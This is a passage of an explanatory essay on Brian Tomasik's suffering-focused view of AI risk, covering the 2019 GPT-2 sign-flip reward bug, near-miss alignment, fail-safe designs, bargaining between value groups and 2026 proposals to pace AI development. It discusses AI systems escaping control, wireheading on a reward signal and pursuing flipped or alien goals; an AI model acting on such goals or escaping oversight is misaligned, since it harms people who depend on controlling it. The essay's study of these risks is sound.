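A sign error of this kind happened in a real system in 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes training language models to write text that human raters liked. The model had 774 million parameters (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*, 2019), which is tiny by current standards. Training rewarded the model for text that raters would score highly and penalized it for drifting too far from natural language.

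While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language while being optimized for the lowest ratings. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, even in response to innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord Toyota workers pull to stop a production line.

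The bug shows that a flipped sign can turn a record of what people dislike into a goal, and that skilled developers can miss the error. It is much weaker evidence about advanced AI, because this model could not stop anyone from switching it off. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, one commenter considers an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on a flipped goal, and puts the chance that it would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million. The commenter expects that it would probably fail to learn at all. Another participant lowers an estimate for this kind of catastrophe from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, still about 33 times Tomasik's threshold.

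The lower estimate depends on the AI starting out ignorant. The same commenter accepts that a sign error could be dangerous if developers gave an explicit goal to an AI that already knew a lot about the world, but doubts they will build AI this way. Language models fall between these cases because they gain much of their knowledge before the training on human ratings begins, as GPT-2 did from a large amount of text, but nobody gives them their goals as a formula to follow literally. Developers would still have less time to notice a mistake if the model was already capable when this training started.

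### Does more alignment research raise or lower the risk?

Tomasik compares the risk of near misses to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is zero at a tax rate of 0% and, in theory, at 100%, with a peak somewhere between. Similarly, if nobody did any alignment research, an advanced AI would have goals nowhere near human values, and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. If alignment research were perfect, the AI would have exactly the right goals, and the risk would be zero again.

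A little more research therefore raises the risk if the world is still short of the peak and lowers it if the world is past it. Tomasik doesn't estimate where the world is now. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he suggests that the risk may be highest when developers know enough to give an AI goals close to human values but not enough to keep control of it. If they kept control, they would probably see that the simulated people were suffering and fix the problem. The kind of research may therefore matter as much as the amount. Better descriptions of human values bring an AI's goals closer to those values, while better ways to correct the AI or switch it off make a near miss less likely to be permanent.

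The curve covers only near misses, and Tomasik doesn't think that near-miss AIs clearly cause more suffering in total than other AIs. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate such agony if it were useful. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand what sentience is and create far less of it than an aligned AI would. But SignFlip and similar, more realistic scenarios might be so bad that they outweigh these reasons for expecting less suffering, even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

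### Would AI without alignment research have random goals?

The left end of the curve, where an AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, may not be a realistic option. People on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, disagreed about this. In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, MichaelStJules (2021) asked how people weigh the s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) that safety work prevents against those it might add. Some AIs that killed everyone might have no interest in consciousness, so preventing extinction could make such suffering more likely.

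Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, answered that everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, whether or not they worry about catastrophe. He expects obvious techniques to produce an AI with goals at least vaguely related to the intended ones, even without specialized alignment research. He compares the situation to a dartboard with a very good bullseye and some terrible areas around it, where missing the board scores zero. He argues that if developers are going to hit the board anyway, they should improve their aim. He makes an exception for designs in which training might produce hidden goals unrelated to the intended ones.

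The 2019 experiment supports his premise, since Ziegler and colleagues considered learning from human ratings important for making AI both capable and safe. But developers who hit the board may not be past the peak of Tomasik's curve. If their darts land near the outer edge, slightly better aim could move them into the terrible areas before it brought them to the center. MichaelStJules similarly objected that the closer an AI's goals are to human ones, the more interested it might be in creating sentient beings, all the way along the scale.

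They also disagreed about how much safety research carries this danger. Byrnes thought most technical work, such as studying what happens when a cosmic ray flips a bit, would help under some plausible values and do no harm under the others. He added that safety researchers might end up advising against giving an AI the full range of human values. MichaelStJules found learning about sign errors useful but came away more uncertain about nearly every project. Another participant defended work to prevent extinction because it could give humanity time to reflect, but warned that people with careers in AI safety are probably biased toward believing their work helps.

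A skeptic might also object that failed alignment would usually leave no people alive. An AI might pursue a stand-in for what its designers wanted, such as keeping its reward signal on, or a process inside it might take over with alien goals. People are complicated to specify, and neither AI would have much reason to keep them alive. If people survived, that would usually mean alignment had worked.

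The last step depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that people survive every success and 5% of failures. Failures then make up about 17% of the futures in which people survive if alignment has a 20% chance of success, and about 83% if it has a 1% chance.

Human survival also matters less to a suffering reducer than to most people. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI creates the victims itself, and could do so even after everyone alive today had died. To rule out near misses, the skeptic would have to show that a failed AI's goals would rarely involve minds of any kind.

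### Gloor's fail-safe proposals

Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more good by researching how to avoid them than by changing the total amount of alignment research. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) develops this approach and credits Tomasik with the central idea. Gloor calls a measure "fail-safe" if it reduces the suffering that an AI would cause after escaping control. He argues that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes may be much easier than achieving one very specific good outcome.

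Gloor wants researchers to first solve the problems that could lead to the worst near misses, so that further progress on alignment is unlikely to cause them. This would lower the peak of Tomasik's curve. Researchers might ask, for example, whether it is safer to write out an AI's goals or to have the AI work them out indirectly.

He also suggests finding out which AI designs would fail worst and concentrating safety work on them. His example is reinforcement learning, which might produce wireheads. A wirehead would need few resources to satisfy its goal, so it could use the rest for other things, including simulations that might involve suffering. A paperclip maximizer would have less to spare, because any matter it used for simulations could have become paperclips. Gloor warns that such work must not speed up development of the designs it is meant to make safe.

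Other measures would make a failure less harmful. Developers could give an AI a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They would need to agree on the checks and make sure the backup took over at the right moment. For early experiments, Gloor proposes "dummy goals", which would be easy to program and interesting enough to use for measuring progress, but fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became superintelligent.

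### Keeping the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

Yudkowsky (2017) addresses SignFlip directly in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that a design should be so different from any such AI that no simple error could turn one into the other. An AI that maximizes V fails this test because a single sign error would make it maximize −V. It is also open to extortion, because an extortionist could work out the most effective threat from its goals.

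An AI's designers could add a decoy to its goals by telling it that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless string of characters to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Yudkowsky explains that the AI would leave this decoy out when it built its successor, because it would realize that nobody would ever bring about the event if its own goals didn't mention it. He suggests that a decoy event that would happen occasionally anyway might avoid this problem.

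He prefers not to give an early AI a complete description of human values. Instead, the AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If people trained it on examples, they would give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse than death, so that it would not learn to tell them apart. In the 2019 bug, by contrast, raters had given sexually explicit text a distinctly low rating, so the flipped model had a clear target. If they had scored all unacceptable text equally, the model would have been less likely to settle on explicit text.

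A drawback of this approach for suffering reducers is that an AI that cannot distinguish suffering from death also cannot make a special effort to prevent suffering. The approach may also be hard to apply to language models, which learn from human writing what people fear most. Developers might still keep that knowledge out of the goals they train into a model, but a model with a flipped goal could still use what it had learned.

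### Can people choose how an uncontrolled AI fails?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik suggests several properties that might make an uncontrolled AI less harmful. It could be inhibited from colonizing space, or at least colonize in less harmful ways. It could also be a minimizer, or have a simple goal that might require fewer suffering subroutines.

Tomasik also suggests giving the AI a goal that takes a lot of resources to pursue. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason not to waste resources on anything else, while one designed to put a single paperclip on each planet could use nearly all its resources to check that it had succeeded. But the maximizer might try to create new universes. The AI with the more modest goal would be easier to compromise with, and it might prefer a smaller universe with fewer planets to deal with. Tomasik therefore doesn't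 treat resource-intensive goals as clearly better.

SignFlip is also a reason to be careful with his preference for minimizers, because an AI that minimizes suffering would become the worst possible AI if the sign of its goal flipped. A safer minimizer would target something that would do little harm in large quantities.

Gloor expects people with almost any values to accept fail-safe measures. Tomasik is less optimistic because he guesses that most AI scientists would want an AI that had killed humanity to at least spread life and complexity through space, which he hopes to prevent.

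He also doubts that the first item on his list would work. If people can stop an AI from colonizing space, they can probably control it altogether, because the two problems seem about equally hard. The other items are partly easier because nobody would have to restrain the AI afterward, but developers would still need to determine what goal it ended up with. Gloor expects safety nets to be easiest to arrange for near misses, because developers who are trying to align an AI already know the risks and are more open to precautions than developers who ignore them.

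## What Tomasik advises: cooperation, slower technology and a ranking of projects

Tomasik advises suffering reducers to cooperate with AI developers, even though most developers have other priorities and many look forward to space colonization, which he expects to add suffering. Suffering reducers can't make AI systems fail safely without the developers' help.

### Why he doesn't try to stop colonization

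Tomasik expects opposition to AI and space colonization to fail. Unless society takes extreme measures, someone will probably keep developing the technology, and whoever does will eventually hold most of the world's power. Those people will tend to want AI and colonization, since people who didn't would have stopped developing the technology. He sees a small chance that suffering reducers could persuade humanity not to colonize space, but he thinks a compromise gives them a much better chance of getting an appreciable part of what they want.

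Tomasik may also be wrong about colonization. He sees about a 30% chance that technological development will prevent more suffering than it causes, and in that case stopping it would be a disaster by his own values. Suffering reducers gain from a compromise whether development turns out to prevent suffering or add to it.

Hostility could also discredit their cause. Tomasik notes that people sometimes associate critics of technology with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs, and animal advocates with the few who use violent tactics. Nearly everyone already cares about preventing suffering, and he doesn't want "suffering reducer" to become a term of abuse. He calls cooperation arguably the only approach that would do more good than harm.

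Tomasik credits this argument to Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term future. Tomasik resisted it at first but then decided that Shulman was right.

In the bargain Tomasik has in mind, suffering reducers accept colonization and its supporters do more to limit the suffering it causes. For example, supporters might agree not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), he adds that supporters should focus on making colonization more humane and better governed instead of more likely. That is a lot to ask of extinction-risk reducers, many of whom work mainly to make a long human future more likely.

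### Cooperating with people you think are harmful

The same essay explains the reasoning with an imaginary fair. Supporters of the text editors Emacs and Vi each have a booth there, and each group considers the other's editor harmful. An hour spent organizing the fair brings each group 10 sign-ups, while an hour on a group's own booth brings that group 15 and its rival none. Each group scores the result as its own sign-ups minus half its rival's.

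| | Vi helps organize | Vi works on its own booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps organize** | Emacs 10, Vi 10 | Emacs −2.5, Vi 20 |
| **Emacs works on its own booth** | Emacs 20, Vi −2.5 | Emacs 7.5, Vi 7.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each group scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other group does, but if both do so, they score 7.5 each instead of 10. Both groups gain from cooperating, even though each would prefer the other to have no sign-ups at all.

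If the fair takes place every year, a group that refuses to help can expect the same treatment next time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which strategies played this game repeatedly, and the most successful ones never defected first but did retaliate. Tomasik therefore wants suffering reducers to offer cooperation first. If supporters of colonization make no move toward reducing suffering, suffering reducers may stop cooperating until that changes. He advises against defecting in secret, because being discovered once could ruin a group's reputation.

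### Two donors who cancel their gifts

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, discusses a practical form of compromise that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2008. Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of a dispute should redirect some of their funding to a cause they both support.

Suppose one donor plans to give $1,000 to a group that promotes colonization, and another plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes it. If the groups are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out. The donors could instead give the $2,000 to research on preventing suffering in digital minds. Colonization would be just as likely, and both donors would have paid for something they value. If the first donor had planned to give $1,500, the other $500 could still go to the group that promotes colonization.

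Tomasik hadn't heard of any organization that arranges such deals, and he suggests some reasons. If one charity achieves twice as much per dollar, a fair deal would cancel $1,000 of its rival's money for every $500 of its own, and the rival may not want to admit that its money achieves less. Many charities also provide services besides campaigning, and some donors give mainly to show which side they are on. A donor could also offer to cancel a gift they never intended to make.

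Trades between individuals may be easier. In *Moral Trade*, Ord imagines that Paul, who doesn't think animals matter morally, agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. She cares much more about animals than about poverty, so both get more of what they want without giving up much.

### What can a small group offer?

Suffering reducers are few, and Tomasik accepts that bargains depend on power. Each side will demand at least what it could expect to get by fighting. But he argues that even a weak side can gain from a bargain if the other side loses little by making its first concessions.

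In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them. Total victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0. The ecologists might care less about insects than about large animals, so they could give up a good deal of suffering wildlife at little cost to themselves. Tomasik represents this with a formula in which animal welfarists who get a result worth *a* leave the ecologists with

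100 − a²/100.

He then uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. The first row below is Tomasik's case, calculated a little more precisely than he calculated it, and the other rows apply his formula to weaker groups.

| Animal welfarists' chance of winning a fight | Their result with a deal | Ecologists' expected result from a fight | Ecologists' result with a deal |
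|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.3 | 80 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 14.7 | 95 | 97.8 |
| 1% | 6.1 | 99 | 99.6 |

A group with a 1% chance of winning gets six times as much from a deal as from a fight. But the stronger side gains only 0.6 points, and negotiating and checking the deal could easily use up more than that. Tomasik acknowledges that this effort can make small trades not worthwhile. The result also depends on the shape he chose for the curve, and he has no data on what colonizers would be willing to give up.

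Some agents might not want a deal. If someone thinks a brain's value grows with the square of its size, half of the available matter is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it, so a 50% chance of getting everything is better than a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. He also expects concern for wild animals to grow, and he wouldn't settle early for too little.

Suffering reducers may not need much bargaining power if the concessions they want are popular and easy to grant. Most people would prefer software that doesn't suffer if it worked nearly as well. A small group may have a more realistic chance of persuading people of this than of offering them a share of the galaxy.

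### Who would enforce the deal?

Repeated games encourage cooperation because the players will meet again. Whoever builds the first AI able to take over the world might never need to cooperate again, and Tomasik accepts that the race to build it resembles a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He argues that the rivals will still face many smaller decisions on the way, each a chance to reward or punish one another. This helps to build trust, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat at the last step. He calls for urgent research on how to make compromise work in the "wild west" of AI development, especially if one side ends up with no opposition.

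Distance would make a deal even harder to enforce after colonization began. Tomasik calculates that each round of negotiation between galaxies across our supercluster would take about 110 million years. He thinks it would be easiest to divide up space before anyone leaves, but then the agreement would last only if the AIs carrying it out kept the same goals for billions of years.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), Tomasik suggests that transparency, the rule of law, democracy and some form of global government could help people compromise. Surveillance and stronger governments would probably make space colonization more likely by preventing catastrophes, which is a drawback for people who want to reduce suffering.

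He also suggests that people with opposing views could come to sympathize with each other. If ecologists and animal welfarists each came to split their concern equally between the two causes, they would choose roughly the policies that a bargain between equals would produce, and nobody would need to enforce them. Tomasik compares this to religious tolerance, which may have developed partly in response to Europe's wars of religion. Mutual sympathy is probably his best answer to the enforcement problem, because people who have come to care about suffering still care about it after they win.

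Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* similarly describes partial convergence on ethics, combined with some kind of trade or compromise, as the most likely way for humanity to deliberately reach a mostly great future.

### Why slower technology could help many values at once

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed "differential intellectual progress". This means prioritizing knowledge that reduces risk over knowledge that increases it, so that work on AI safety stays ahead of work on AI capabilities. Tomasik adopts the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), but would replace "risk" with "suffering".

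Tomasik argues that a race pressures developers to build whatever wins, even if it falls well short of their own goals and ignores everyone else's. With more time, they could negotiate with people who hold other values and add safeguards against suffering subroutines and sentient simulations. He imagines people in the Middle Ages who develop technology so fast that they are about to build general AI. Their ideas and institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed centuries of political and philosophical progress.

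Tomasik considers war a major cause of AI races, as it was of the race to build nuclear weapons. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, he guesses that a future shaped by an AI race could be 10%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than one shaped by slow, cautious development.

Caution could backfire if the most reckless developers kept going while everyone else stopped to think, because the careful ones would be less likely to win. Tomasik thinks the result might be slightly worse if the United States slowed down and China didn't, because China was more authoritarian and less concerned about animals. But he expects this effect to be very small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide. Most civilian technology crosses borders, and slower American military research would reduce the pressure on other countries.

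Different projects look good when the goal is to reduce suffering instead of risk. Disaster shelters, for example, reduce the risk of extinction, but Tomasik probably opposes them because they make colonization more likely without making people more humane. He also uses them to show that better education isn't always good for everyone. Suppose 10 people work for shelters and 1 person works against them, a difference of 9. If education makes both groups a hundred times larger, the difference grows to 900, even though the ratio is the same.

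### AI safety or pandemic prevention?

Tomasik once thought suffering reducers might have good reason to prevent pandemics and nuclear wars, because most such disasters would leave survivors who might then be more likely to go to war and race to build AI. But in July 2015 he added a note to his Center on Long-Term Risk essay on catastrophic risks, withdrawing his support for reducing extinction risks other than AI. His main reason was that some threats, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed to have a significant chance of killing everyone.

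The essay cites a 2008 survey whose median estimates were a 30% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than a million people and a 2% chance of one that kills everyone. On those figures, such a pandemic is 14 times as likely to leave survivors as to cause extinction. Tomasik's reversal therefore makes sense only if humanity's survival would add more than 14 times as much suffering as preventing a lesser pandemic would avoid. He could believe this, given how much suffering he expects in space, but that belief relies heavily on his most speculative estimates, whereas preventing a pandemic would certainly spare people alive today.

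AI differs from other extinction risks because Tomasik expects most uncontrolled AIs to colonize space anyway, so he can support AI safety without making colonization much more likely. His aims also overlap most with those of extinction-risk reducers on AI. On other risks, the bargain would still require him to let them go ahead with their work.

### How he ranks the projects

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI, Tomasik scores projects out of 10 by their value to suffering reducers. He calls the scores rough subjective guesses.

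| Project | Score | A main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Study whether human-controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering | 10 | People should know the answer before pushing far in either direction |
| Promote AI safety that focuses on suffering | 10 | Almost nobody was working on it |
| Work on controlling AI and giving it the intended values | 4 | More likely good than bad, but it could increase suffering |
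| Study the economics and politics of AI's rise | 3 | Many scenarios are unexplored, but technological change is hard to steer |
| Promote cooperation on an AI's values | 2 | Very hard to achieve |
| Make the arrival of brain emulations safer | 2 | A clearer benefit, but AI built from scratch may come first |
| Influence the values of those likely to control AI | 2 | Less cooperative than other projects |
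| Promote a single world power over several rivals | 1 | Less conflict, but helping the leader could worsen the race |

Tomasik's low score for cooperation is for promoting an ideal that he doesn't expect anyone to achieve, such as guiding AI by what everyone would want after long reflection. This project is narrower than compromise in general, which he elsewhere calls one of the most important projects for suffering reducers.

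The first project may never produce an answer, though Tomasik jokes that it has no drawbacks. His own estimate of 52% in favor of human control is barely above even odds. Fail-safe designs would be useful whatever the answer.

Tomasik recommends what he calls a mixed strategy, in which people who want to reduce suffering work mainly on questions specific to suffering. His reason is that many more talented people already work on AI safety, a field he expects to need thousands of researchers eventually. Suffering reducers should still give money and other help to AI safety when good opportunities arise, and those particularly suited to the work could do it themselves. Supporting AI safety is also a way to cooperate, because people with many different values share that cause.

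### Where he has recommended giving money

Tomasik has changed his mind about AI safety more than once. In 2009 he donated to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for research on a topic related to suffering. By 2010 he worried that its work might do more harm than good, and he went back to funding Vegan Outreach, which encourages people to stop eating meat. In 2014, on Reducing Suffering, he endorsed MIRI again as likely to be beneficial, though he warned that the effect was very uncertain. He was less sure about the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, because it also worked on other extinction risks.

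By 2018 Tomasik's top recommendation was the Foundational Research Institute, which he had co-founded and which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a note from June 27, 2022, he ranked the Center for Reducing Suffering first because it needed money more, with the Center on Long-Term Risk close behind. He advises both organizations. The Center for Reducing Suffering also recommends compromise, which it suggests might let rival factions each achieve 80% of their aims.

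However, he planned to give his own wealth to animal charities, and named the Humane Slaughter Association as his favorite. He explained that research on the far future can feel very abstract, and that it is hard to know whether it does any good. He wanted some of his resources to reduce suffering more concretely, so that he wouldn't feel he might be wasting his life on speculation.

### How the advice has aged

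Tomasik's timetable assumed there was plenty of time. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay on AI, he set aside 5 to 10 years to decide whether human control was desirable, another 5 to 10 to build contacts with AI developers, and 10 to 20 to lobby for safety funding, though the stages could overlap. His median estimate for human-level AI was around 2100, and he would have been surprised to see it within 50 years. In November 2015 he leaned toward the view that powerful software tools would arrive long before competent autonomous agents.

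AI has advanced much faster than that. By late 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading labs. The period he set aside for the first question, counted from 2014, ended by 2024 without an answer. He allowed that he might be wrong, and noted that early safety work would matter most if AI arrived sooner than people expected. By that reasoning, direct work on AI safety may now deserve a score above 4.

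His advice on slowing AI down needs a similar update. He thought slower progress would probably be better, and he wanted governments to spend less on AI research. But he advised against lobbying to restrict AI developers, "in the short term at least", because he saw the developers as essential allies and thought no project would produce anything dangerous for a decade or two. He added that developers might one day want restrictions themselves.

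Some now do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would let the government block risky training. The laws could also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

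Supporting such measures would no longer mean confronting all developers, so Tomasik's main objection to restrictions is weaker now. His warning about selective caution still applies, and it is a reason to prefer rules that also cover a company's competitors over relying on that company alone to delay. Amodei says, for example, that Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks or more. Tomasik doubted that governments could ever fully control AI development, and thought that pushing for more safety research might remain the better use of effort.

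Supporters of suffering-focused AI governance, a field proposed in 2026, would apply his priorities to policies like these. They want to ask whether measures that others support for reasons such as national security or preventing extinction would also reduce suffering, and how to change those that wouldn't. They would give particular attention to animals, the long-term future and possible suffering in machines. This resembles Tomasik's bargain, because they would seek changes to other people's plans instead of opposing them. But to judge a policy that makes human control of AI more likely, they would still need an answer to the question he hoped to settle first.
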